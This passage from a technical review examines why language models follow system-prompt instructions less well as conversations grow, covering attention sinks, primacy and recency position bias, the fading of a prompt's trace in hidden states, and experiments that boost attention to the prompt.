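*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of what each token adds to the output, $\lVert\alpha_{tj}f(x_j)\rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is the token's transformed value vector. A sink with 60% of the attention and a value of length 0.05 counts for 0.03. Instructions with 8% of the attention and values of length 1 count for 0.08, which falls to 0.02 if their attention falls to 2%. The measure discounts sinks wherever they occur, without a list of tokens to exclude. But it ignores direction, so it can miss that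 two large contributions cancel each other out. Like $\pi$, it also misses relay.

Researchers can also change the attention directly and check how the replies change. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) studies the effect of boosting attention to the instructions by a constant. In its theory, a model breaks an instruction when competing text dominates the computation, and the boost shifts the balance back toward the instruction. In the share formula, adding a constant to the instructions' logits raises $g$ by the same amount. An increase of 1.5 would bring their share from 2% back to about 8%. Xiang also found that boosting a French-only instruction made two small Qwen models follow it more often.

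Sinks can also interfere with interventions. Split-softmax, the method Li and colleagues used, multiplies the weights of all system prompt tokens by the same factor. If these tokens include the sink, then in the table's second row a strength of $k=0.5$ raises the instructions only from 2% to 2.5%, while the sink rises from 60% to 76%. The method still shifts the balance, since the conversation's share falls from 38% to 21%. But because the sink receives most of the added attention, this might be one reason the method did less well than repeating the prompt towards the end of a conversation.

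### Does attention explain a reply?

These problems are part of an older dispute about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much the output would change if an input word changed slightly. The two were often uncorrelated across various language tasks. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that led to the same prediction.

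Attention sinks can make this happen in a chat model. Suppose the system prompt and the conversation each contain a token whose value vector is close to zero. Moving 60% of a head's attention from the system prompt's token to the conversation's token would lower $\pi$ by 60 percentage points and leave the reply practically unchanged.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Finding other weights that give the same prediction doesn't make the learned ones meaningless, because a test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones, and another checks how much the weights vary between training runs. A third takes alternative weights that reproduced a model's predictions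 and uses them as fixed weights in a simple diagnostic. They performed poorly there, which suggests that the learned weights had captured something useful.

Researchers could test claims about system prompts in a similar way. They could make a head spread its attention evenly over the prompt's tokens. If the replies follow the instructions just as well, the head's learned pattern within the prompt doesn't explain why the model follows them. Researchers could also check whether a decline appears across heads, models and conversations before basing an explanation on one plot.

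*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to rank input words when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Gradients, one such method, have an advantage here because they follow every route through the network, including relay. Tian and Zhang's gradient-based measure fell along with attention in their code models, so the two don't always disagree. But gradients can also mislead. After ten replies in French, low saliency may mean only that the instruction to use French has become redundant, not that the model is about to break it.

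To test whether a model still uses its instructions after $\pi$ has fallen, researchers could change only the instructions and see whether the next reply changes. To show that lost attention caused the drift, they would need to restore the instructions' earlier share of attention late in the conversation and check whether adherence returns to its earlier level.

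## If models favour both ends of the context, why would a prompt at the start fade?

Language models often use text at the beginning of the context (primacy bias) or at the end (recency bias) better than text in the middle. Primacy bias should help a system prompt because it comes first, but this advantage seems to shrink as the context window fills up. Even the best position in a long context can be worse than the same position in a short one.

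### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence for both biases comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and a set of short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages a search system ranked as most relevant among those without it. The researchers moved the answer passage around and measured accuracy on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, the results by position were:

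| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of questions correctly with no passages, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Its U-shaped accuracy curve is well known, but the effect was much weaker in Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B's accuracy hardly rose again when the answer was at the end.

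These models are now long out of date. The test also changed only the position of the passage containing the answer, not the position of the instructions. Every input began with an instruction to answer from the search results and ended with the question.

### Why the start has an advantage

Under the causal mask, information from an early token has more routes to the end of the context than information from a late one, because any token in between can relay it. In a three-layer model reading five tokens, 15 routes lead from the first token to the last position. The last token has only one route, through its own position in every layer.

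*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) uses these routes to bound how much each input token can affect the final hidden state. Everything the model needs from the context has to fit into that one vector, so the model can lose sensitivity to some tokens, which is called over-squashing. A token with more routes has more ways to affect that vector. The proof treats attention weights as independent of the input, which they aren't in a real model.

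Gemini 1.5 showed a matching pattern. It was much better at naming the first digit when a zero came before a long run of ones than at naming the last digit when the zero came after them. On the last-digit task, it started wrongly answering "one" at about 300 digits. Long runs of identical digits are an extreme case, though, and a hint to check carefully helped a lot.

The number of routes overstates the advantage, because each route counts only as much as the product of its attention weights. The effect is still large if every head spreads its attention evenly. For a four-token context, the table gives each token's share of the influence on the last position when each layer replaces a token's vector with an average over the tokens it can see:

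| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that influence keeps shifting toward the start with depth, even when attention is uneven. In a model with only attention layers and no position encoding, all influence eventually comes from the first token.

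This helps a system prompt less than it might seem, because the first token is often a fixed marker that carries no instructions. Wu and colleagues also proved that a whole block of opening tokens keeps its influence under a prefix mask, which lets those tokens attend to each other in both directions, but standard chat models don't use such a mask.

### Why the end has an advantage

Theories broadly agree on primacy but disagree about recency. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, attributes recency bias to residual connections, which add each layer's output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The last token therefore keeps some of its own information at every layer. If attention is spread evenly and each layer mixes in a fraction $a$ of other tokens' information, the last token's influence on itself after $H$ layers includes a term $(1-a)^H$. No other token's influence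 on the last token includes this term.

For a long context, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end:

$$\rho(x)=(1-a)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}a^r(1-a)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln\frac1x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The first term is a spike at the last token. In the sum, $r$ is the number of layers in which information moves by attention instead of staying where it is. With 24 layers and $a=0.1$, the first 1% of the context has 14% of the influence, the last token alone has 8%, and a 1% stretch in the middle has about 0.5%.

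Chowdhury checked the theory on Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, measuring how sensitive the final hidden state was to each input position. The sensitivities formed a U-shape before any training. Their rank correlation with the formula was 0.99, and removing RoPE made almost no difference.

However, the formula gives the bonus to a single token, which in a chat is usually part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The bonus therefore can't explain why a model favours the user's latest message. In the trained network, the advantage extended over more of the recent text, which suggests that training creates much of the recency bias that matters in conversation.

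In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) also include residual connections and position encodings. They show that whether influence collapses onto the start in a very deep model depends on the total amount of mixing attention does across the layers. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) attributes recency to a positional bias that directly favours tokens near the output. Barbero and colleagues think models learn to favour recent tokens because nearby words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

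Wu and colleagues studied how a preference for nearby text competes with the growing number of routes. With an ALiBi-style penalty of $m$ per token of distance, a token $d$ positions back has a cumulative influence of roughly

$$\binom{t+d}{d}e^{-md}$$

after $t+1$ layers. The binomial counts the routes, and the exponential is the penalty. Their product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. In a 32-layer model, that is about 50 tokens for the steepest slope in the eight-head design described earlier, $m=1/2$, and about 8,000 for the gentlest, $m=1/256$.

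In such a model, a system prompt's influence relative to other text would grow until the prompt was that far back, then shrink. RoPE produces a similar but gentler trade-off in their analysis, which assumes queries and keys start out nearly aligned and the model uses only the slowest rotations. Real models with RoPE may therefore have no such peak.

### Architecture isn't the whole explanation

When Liu and colleagues tested the Llama 2 family, the 13B and 70B models favoured both ends of the context, but the 7B model favoured almost only the end. This suggests that the architecture alone doesn't produce the U-shaped accuracy curve. So the 7B model, in which Li and colleagues measured attention, had little primacy bias to protect its system prompt.

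Training data can also create or reduce the bias. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to look up an item's label among eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured the start, and position encodings partly offset this. A U-shape appeared only when the answers in the training data were always at the beginning or the end. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long text largely removed its weakness in the middle.

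Liu and colleagues found little evidence that chat training teaches models to favour the start, as it might because instructions usually come first in the examples. MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve before instruction training too, and the training reduced the gap between its best and worst positions from nearly 10 percentage points to about 4.

### The best position can still get worse

A U-shaped curve compares positions in contexts of the same length. Instruction drift concerns text that stays in the same position while the context grows. A system prompt can therefore keep its advantage over text in the middle and still lose influence as the conversation gets longer.

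Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and its 16,000-token version, and both were right about 88% of the time when the context contained only the answer passage. When other passages followed the answer passage, the 16,000-token version scored 76.9% with 10 passages in total, 75.7% with 20 and 73.4% with 30. The first position was the best in all three cases, but accuracy was always lower than with no competing text. Most of the loss came from the first nine extra passages.

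Chowdhury's formula gives a similar result. In the example with 24 layers, a system prompt that makes up the first 10% of the context has 43% of the influence. When the context is ten times as long, the same prompt makes up 1% of it and has 14% of the influence. That is a drop by a factor of about three, compared with ten for uniform attention in a single layer. The drop is smaller because later tokens relay information from the prompt.

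A system prompt also starts out with both advantages. In the first round, a 500-token prompt followed by a 50-token question is at the start of the context and also near the end. After a few long messages, it is only near the start. If recency bias had been helping the model follow the prompt, adherence could drop early in the conversation even if primacy bias stayed just as strong.

### Primacy weakens as the window fills up

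Newer models don't always favour the start of a long context. *HELMET* (2024), a long-context benchmark, placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end. Some, such as Llama 3, still tended to favour the start, but on long inputs performance was often better for facts in the middle than for those at the start.

*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that may explain why earlier studies disagreed. The researchers tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In each input, they placed a few facts, such as who is younger than whom, at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. This text filled between 6% and 100% of the window.

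The U-shape was clearest when the input took up no more than half the window. Beyond that, accuracy for facts at the beginning fell to or below accuracy for facts in the middle, while accuracy for facts at the end held up. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions with the facts at the end and worst with them at the beginning. Earlier studies with inputs of up to 6,000 tokens had generally found a U-shape, but one with inputs of about 100,000 tokens had not. Veseli and colleagues suspect that models learn the U-shape from short training texts, which are more common than long ones.

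This could explain some of the drift that Li and colleagues saw. If each message had 150 tokens, eight rounds would fill 59% of LLaMA2-chat-70B's 4,096-token window, past the point where primacy weakened in Veseli and colleagues' tests.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. The models in *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* strayed from their brief when their context windows were almost empty. Half of a million-token window is 500,000 tokens, far more than most chats reach. Veseli and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the halfway point may be different in current models.

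### Rules that change position as the chat grows

Suppose an operator writes a 4,000-token system prompt with an important rule halfway through. When the user asks a short first question, the rule is near the middle of the context. Once the context has grown to 40,000 tokens, the rule is only 5% of the way in. If the U-shape held at every length, the model should get better at using the rule as the conversation went on, which is the opposite of drift.

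Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators and fed them to the trained Qwen2-0.5B. The model's sensitivity spiked at the boundaries between excerpts and followed a smaller U-shape within each one. If the markers between chat messages have the same effect, rules in the middle of a system prompt could still be at a disadvantage even when the prompt as a whole is near the start of the context. However, Chowdhury measured sensitivity, which doesn't necessarily predict whether a model follows a rule.

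The relative position of an early user message also changes as the context grows. If a user asks for short answers at token 4,000, the request is recent at first, in the middle when the context reaches 8,000 tokens, and a tenth of the way in at 40,000. If the U-shape holds, the model should neglect the request for a while and then use it more again, unless primacy bias has weakened by then. The latest user message is always near the end of the context, so a request there that conflicts with the system prompt benefits from recency bias.

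### Finding a fact is not the same as following a rule

Nearly all of this evidence, like the tests of retrieval heads, comes from questions that name what the model has to find. Standing rules usually lack such a cue, so these tests may make early instructions look easier to use than they are.

But a system prompt has an advantage over a fact in a retrieval test. Liu and colleagues gave models a list of up to 300 pairs of random strings and asked for the string paired with a given one. With the request at the end, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 16,000-token version fell to 45.6% at the worst position. When they also put the request before the list, its accuracy was perfect. The tokens in the list could then attend to the request, so the model could pick out the right pair as it processed the list. A system prompt likewise comes before the whole conversation, so every later message can take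 up information from it.

The extra copy of the request barely helped on the Wikipedia questions, though. Recognising that a passage answers a question takes more interpretation than matching an identical string. Applying a rule to an unexpected request is probably more like recognising an answer.

Veseli and colleagues separated finding information from using it by pairing each reasoning question with a simpler one about a fact it depended on. Llama-3.1-70B answered 76% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the simpler question right, and 42% when it got the simpler question wrong. Finding the fact therefore didn't guarantee a correct answer. Position made much less difference to reasoning when the simpler answer was right, so the bias seems to act mainly on finding the information. If rules work the same way, distance would mainly affect whether the model finds the rule at all.

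### Wording mattered more than placement

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested the placement of an instruction rather than a fact. The instruction told models to check files by opening each one individually, although they had a tool that could process the files in a batch. Across 192 sessions, Shin put the instruction in the system message, the user message or the description of a tool, or repeated it in several places. Compliance was lowest, at 26%, when the instruction was in the tool description and highest, at 65%, when it was repeated.

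Shin also varied the framing of the request, for example by forbidding batch reading, invoking a senior auditor or mentioning a deadline. Framing accounted for 35.8% of the variance in compliance, about four times as much as placement (8.9%).

That comparison probably overstates the role of wording. Shin's example of the neutral version is "check these files", which doesn't ask the model to read each file individually. If that was the whole request, some of the effect comes from whether the model received the rule. The paper also attributes the same two percentages to another experiment, which varied the framing but not the placement, so it isn't clear which experiment they come from.

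The placements also differ in ways other than position. Software often puts tool descriptions near the start of the context, next to the system prompt, so the low score for that placement may reflect how models treat that kind of text rather than how far back it is. Repetition changes the number of copies as well as their position. Shin also didn't vary the length of the conversation before the task, so the results don't show how compliance changes as an instruction gets further away. In a separate experiment, removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 75%, a bigger change than moving the instruction ever produced.

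## How fast does the prompt's trace fade inside the model, and does restoring attention stop it?

To measure directly how much of a prompt still reaches later tokens, Xiang changed the prompt in several small models, kept everything after it the same, and measured how much the models' hidden states changed. The difference shrank roughly as a power law in the number of tokens since the prompt. Raising attention to the prompt removed most of this fading but made the models' predictions somewhat worse.

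### Two prompts, one continuation

Xiang put the same human-written passage after two different prompts, for example one beginning "It was raining in Paris today" and another with snow instead of rain. Any difference in the hidden states at a given token of the passage must then come from the prompt, either directly or through earlier tokens. If the model had written its own continuation of each prompt, the two texts would soon have differed, and a difference in the hidden states could have come from the prompt or from the new text. Using the same passage excludes any influence the prompt has through the model's own earlier replies.

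The main test used 400 pairs of prompts averaging about 26 tokens, split equally among prompts that differed by one word, paraphrases, English sentences with French translations, and unrelated sentences. Each pair came with eight Wikipedia passages. Xiang compared the hidden states in 16-token windows at doubling distances, up to 1,024 tokens for the Pythia models and 2,048 for Qwen2.5.

Averaging the difference over the eight passages leaves the prompt's trace, the part that doesn't depend on what follows the prompt. Xiang fitted its size to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. With $\alpha=1$, the trace halves each time the distance doubles. A prompt's share of attention shrinks at the same rate when attention is spread evenly over a text much longer than the prompt. With $\alpha=0.6$, each doubling leaves 66% of the trace, and with $\alpha=0.35$ it leaves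 78%.

### Why the trace must eventually vanish

Xiang proved an upper limit on the difference that two prompts can leave in the last layer:

$$\delta_L(t)\le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

Here $\delta_L(t)$ is the length of the difference at the $t$-th token of the shared passage, $L$ is the number of layers and $P$ is the length of the longer prompt. The constant $C_L$ depends on the model but not on $t$ or $P$. In big-O notation, $\delta_L(t)$ is $O(P(\log t)^{L-1}/t)$.

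The proof goes through the model layer by layer. The passage's tokens enter the first layer with the same vectors in both runs, so their outputs from that layer can differ only through direct attention to the prompt. If a head's logits all lie within a range of width $\Delta$, the prompt's share of the head's attention is at most $Pe^{\Delta}/t$, as in the argument of Veličković and colleagues. The difference after one layer is therefore at most a constant times $P/t$.

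In the second layer, a token can also attend to earlier tokens of the passage, which by now carry traces of their own. The average of those traces is about

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{P}{j}\approx\frac{P\ln t}{t}$$

At $t=1{,}000$, the sum of $1/j$ is about 7.5, so relay can carry several times as much of the prompt as direct attention. The third layer averages the second layer's traces, which adds another factor of $\ln t$, and each later layer adds one more, up to $L-1$ in total. Relay slows the fading but can't stop it, because any power of $\ln t$ eventually grows more slowly than $t$.

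The theorem applies to models that normalise each vector, rescaling it to a standard length, before attention and before the feed-forward network. Most current designs do this, and it keeps the logits bounded. The proof also assumes that no vector is too close to zero before normalisation, since rescaling a tiny vector would magnify small differences. Xiang checked this assumption on the texts in the experiments but didn't prove it for all texts. The theorem doesn't cover sliding windows, ALiBi or logit multipliers that grow with length, such as Nakanishi's.

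For trained models, the limit is far too loose to predict anything at ordinary lengths, because it becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$. In Pythia-160m, the typical spread of logits was about 2 before training. After training, it was 17 to 18 in the first three layers and at least 69 in deep layers. With a spread of 17 and a 30-token prompt, $Pe^{\Delta}$ is about 700 million tokens, while the model's context window is 2,048 tokens. Measured exponents below 1 therefore neither support nor contradict the theorem.

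The same limit applies to the model's next-token probabilities. Two different prompts followed by the same text must eventually lead to almost the same prediction. Many small influences could still add up over a long reply, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without bound.

### A simplified network

To see whether the logarithms were real or just a by-product of the proof, Xiang solved a simplified network exactly. Every head spreads its attention evenly, and layer $l$ multiplies what it receives by a constant $c_l$:

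$$\delta_l(t)=\delta_{l-1}(t)+\frac{c_l}{P+t}\Big(P+\sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{l-1}(j)\Big),\qquad \delta_0=0$$

The $P$ inside the brackets is direct attention to the prompt, and the sum is relay. With a 30-token prompt and $c_l=1$, the trace after one layer falls from 0.23 at token 100 to 0.03 at token 1,000, a loss of 87%. After two layers it falls from 0.80 to 0.16, a loss of 80%, so the deeper layer holds more of the prompt and loses a smaller share of it. Because the logarithms appear in this network, no proof could remove them from the general limit.

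Untrained Pythia models behaved much like this. When Xiang fitted the formula to the first layer of untrained Pythia-1b, it gave a prompt length of 28.8 tokens, close to the true average of 25.7. With one new constant per layer, the formula also fit the deeper layers' curves well. It didn't fit the first layers of untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, possibly because their feed-forward networks process the attention output before it reaches the next layer.

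### Training makes the trace fade faster

One might expect a trained model to keep hold of its prompt better than a network with random weights. Beyond the first layers, Xiang found the opposite. The table gives the exponent $\alpha$, averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Middle layer | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
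| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Deeper layers mostly have exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5 before training and 0.55 to 0.7 after it. From 16 to 1,024 tokens, an exponent of 0.36 leaves 22% of the trace, and an exponent of 0.66 leaves 6%. The first layer of trained models comes closest to pure dilution, although in Qwen2.5 its attention swings above and below the $1/t$ curve.

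The size of the change to the prompt hardly affected the exponent. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, it was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a single changed word. The trace of a paraphrase faded more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59. A bigger change does leave a bigger initial trace, and under a power law with an exponent of 0.65, a trace that starts ten times larger takes about 35 times as many tokens to shrink to the same size.

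Averaging over passages may also overstate how much influence a system prompt loses. An instruction about medication, for example, should affect a question about painkillers much more than a passage about trains. If the prompt changes the hidden state in a different direction for each passage, those changes partly cancel in the average. When Xiang calculated the exponent without this cancellation, it was 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67 in layers 6 to 11 of trained Pythia-160m, so some of the apparent fading came from the trace changing direction from passage to passage rather than shrinking.

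The prompts also weren't useful for predicting the passages, because a sentence about a fisherman doesn't help to predict an unrelated Wikipedia article. When Xiang replaced the articles with Wikipedia sentences in random order, the trace faded more slowly in deep layers, and Pythia-1b's exponents there dropped by 0.09 to 0.18. Coherent text may give those layers more relevant recent material to attend to, which would make the difference an effect of competition rather than length, but Xiang didn't test this explanation.

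All these exponents come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training. Xiang does not establish whether the system prompt's trace fades at a different rate in a model trained on dialogue.

Some evidence comes from larger models, measured in their predictions instead of their hidden states. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about animals, then fed each poem back to it after other prompts and measured how much the probabilities of the poem's tokens changed. Asking the model to rate the poem instead of writing it changed them by 0.034 on average, while rewording the request to write it changed them by 0.010.

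In the curve Marklová and colleagues fitted, the effect of asking for a rating halved between tokens 10 and 100. It faded in all five models tested, three of them chat models, but in gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it stayed distinctly larger throughout the poem than the effect of rewording. The curve is an exponential that levels off, which would mean a lasting influence. A power law would leave none, and a hundred tokens is too few to tell which is right.

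### Where the trace travels

Xiang also split the output of each attention layer in Pythia-160m into a direct part, from attention to the prompt, and a relay part, from attention to later tokens. In the untrained model, the relay part accounted for 73% of the squared difference in layer 2 and 97% in layer 11 at the end of the passage. The relay part barely faded in deep layers, while the direct part faded with an exponent of about 0.7 throughout. The prompt's trace lasts a long time in untrained networks because their evenly spread attention keeps copying everything forward.

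This changed early in training. Between steps 128 and 512, when the model had read roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens, the exponent in layer 11 rose from 0.41 to 0.68. Attention became more selective over the same steps, and the relay part began to fade, though it still made up most of the remaining trace at step 512.

Attention sinks formed after the fading had begun, so they can't have started it in this model. Up to step 1,000, or about 2 billion training tokens, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention in every layer checked. In layer 7, its share reached 3% by step 4,000 and 9% by the end of training. Sinks could still affect the fading in larger models, where they are much stronger.

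The split is harder to interpret at the end of training. In layers 6 to 11, the direct part has an exponent of about 0.4 and the relay part about 0.2, but their sum has an exponent of about 0.6. The sum can shrink faster than either part because the two point in partly opposite directions. For example, if the direct part falls from 10 to 5 and an opposing relay part falls from 6 to 4, the sum falls from 4 to 1. Some of this cancellation is automatic, because attention that leaves the prompt must go to later tokens. The evidence that training suppresses relay therefore comes mainly from the early checkpoints.

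Attention to the prompt predicted how fast the trace faded only around steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, it missed prompt information relayed through other tokens. Later, most attention to the prompt went to sinks and punctuation that carried nothing specific to it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in small models, where raising attention to prepositions, articles and punctuation by 16% to 24% did not improve prediction overall.

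### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a boost to the logits of the prompt's tokens that grows as the text gets longer:

$$s_{tj}\;\to\;s_{tj}+b\,\ln\frac{n}{P}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in view and $b$ sets the strength of the boost. The boost skips the prompt's first token, which avoids strengthening an attention sink there. In the share formula, it raises the prompt's advantage $g$ by $b\ln(n/P)$. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a 30-token prompt gets 3% of that attention after another 1,000 tokens. It would get about 15% with $b=0.5$, and about half with $b=1$ however long the text became.

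At full strength, the boost almost stopped the fading in untrained Pythia-160m, where the exponent in layer 11 fell from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Some fading remained because trained heads also shift attention towards other text for reasons besides the number of tokens. In a preliminary run on early checkpoints, the remaining exponent closely matched the remaining decline in attention to the prompt.

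Xiang also fitted a separate boost to each head to stop its attention to a typical prompt token from falling. With these boosts, the trace in the trained model grew slightly with distance, but perplexity rose by at least 140%. The boosts made the model so much worse at predicting text that this result provides little evidence about how the model normally works.

The single boost did less damage, but any large change to attention might alter the exponent. As a control, Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage, just after the prompt. The table gives the exponent in layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m and the rise in perplexity:

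| Strength $b$ | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo boosted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The prompt boost slows the fading much more than the placebo does, so disruption alone can't explain its effect. But the placebo also had an effect in layer 6, where it lowered the exponent from 0.56 to 0.34 at full strength, while the prompt boost lowered it to 0.11. Xiang attributes the placebo's effect to relay, because the first words of the passage already carry some information from the prompt.

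The rise in perplexity depends partly on the text. These passages had nothing to do with their prompts, so attending to the prompt mostly interfered with prediction. In a preliminary run with text the model had written from the prompt, a full-strength boost raised perplexity by 8.3%, compared with 14% on human-written text. A system prompt is normally relevant to the conversation, so perplexity might rise less in a real chat too.

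This is good evidence that the trace fades because attention to the prompt falls, and that dilution accounts for much of the fall in this model. It doesn't show how much of the trace a model needs to follow an instruction. A small trace of "reply in French" might be enough to make the first word French, and the French already in the reply could then lead the model to continue in French.

### Answer only in French

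Xiang next tested how the boost affects behaviour, using small chat models with a system prompt telling them to answer only in French. Without the boost, 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's outputs were entirely in French when it had to write 2,048 tokens. A boost with $b=0.5$ raised this to 94%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84% without the boost and 94% to 100% with every boost tried.

The boosts also raised the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed its instruction in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

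A conversation of eight turns avoided that problem. The user asked in English for the next chapter of a story each time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could end its replies naturally. Xiang ran 32 conversations per condition and compared growing boosts with constant ones of the same average strength:

| Condition | French in the last three turns | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| No boost | 81–87% (range after turn 1) | 78% |
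| Growing, $b=0.1$ | 90% | 84% |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 84% |
| Growing, $b=0.25$ | 96% | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 88% |

The differences are small. The best condition kept 29 of 32 conversations in French (91%), compared with 25 (78%) without a boost. Xiang describes the results as trends. The boosted replies were about 10% shorter but no more repetitive.

A boost that grew to offset the steady loss of attention did not clearly beat a constant one, as it should have if that loss were the main problem. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from extra attention to the instruction, regardless of the boost's shape. Without any boost, the share of French was 90% in the first turn and between 81% and 87% afterwards, which looks more like one early drop than a decline that continues as the conversation gets longer.

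A rule to reply in French is also easy to keep following, because each French reply makes the next one more likely to be in French. A growing boost might help more with a rule that doesn't affect the replies until a user raises a particular subject, but Xiang didn't test one.

### Smooth decline or sudden drops?

Li and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level during each reply and dropped sharply between replies. This is hard to reconcile with Xiang's description of instruction drift as a consequence of a growing context rather than of any particular pattern of dialogue. Smooth dilution can explain why the share stays nearly level during replies late in a conversation, when one reply adds little to the total context, but not why it drops between them.

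The two experiments differ in ways that could hide a conflict between their results or create one. Xiang's main tests used continuous text, which has no turn boundaries where a drop could occur. Their measurement windows, at 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, were also far enough apart that a stepwise decline could look smooth. Li and colleagues tracked attention token by token through real turns, but in a single head.

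The markers between turns may draw attention away from the content. In *MARS-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models the same sports commentary either as one long message or as a 20-turn dialogue. Most models answered questions about it less accurately when it was a dialogue. OpenAI's o1 scored 81 with one message and 63 with the dialogue, though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 92 both times. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, splitting the commentary over 20 turns cut attention to the key content by a factor of 2.6, and the markers that close each message drew a noticeable amount of attention.

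That measurement concerns facts in the commentary, not a system prompt. Besides its extra markers, the dialogue may also have contained extra text, such as the model's replies. Still, markers could make the prompt's share of attention fall in steps rather than smoothly. Suppose a 100-token system prompt has an advantage of 3 over ordinary text, and each marker has the same advantage over the prompt. One marker then takes as much attention as about 400 ordinary tokens. With 2,000 ordinary tokens in the context, the prompt gets 50% of the head's attention. A 200-token reply lowers this to 48%. A 200-token user message with three new markers then lowers it to 36%, compared with 46% without the markers.

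An experiment could test this by keeping the words fixed and changing only the turn boundaries. Researchers would give a chat model the same system prompt and text, once as a single message and once divided into 20 turns, adding neutral tokens to the single message to keep the lengths equal. They would record the prompt's share of attention at every token and in every head, excluding attention sinks. Running each version with two different system prompts would show whether the prompt's trace in the hidden states drops at the same points as its share of attention.

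If the drops appear only in the divided version, the boundaries cause them. If they appear in both versions wherever the user's words begin, what the user wrote causes them. Swapping the user and assistant labels on the same words would then show whether the model reacts to the label or to the words. If neither version has drops, the staircase that Li and colleagues saw may be specific to the head or the model they chose.

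## Does fading attention explain the failures seen in long conversations, or do other causes do more?

Fading attention probably contributes to failures in long conversations, but it doesn't explain all of them. Models often break one rule while following another from the same document. They can follow a new rule late in a conversation as well as they followed the first one at the start, and they can drift even when the conversation can't draw attention away from the instruction. Imitation of earlier replies, conflicting requests and training on short exchanges explain some of these patterns better. None of the behavioural studies discussed here measured attention, so they can show only whether the failures match what fading attention would produce.

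### Some rules fade while others hold

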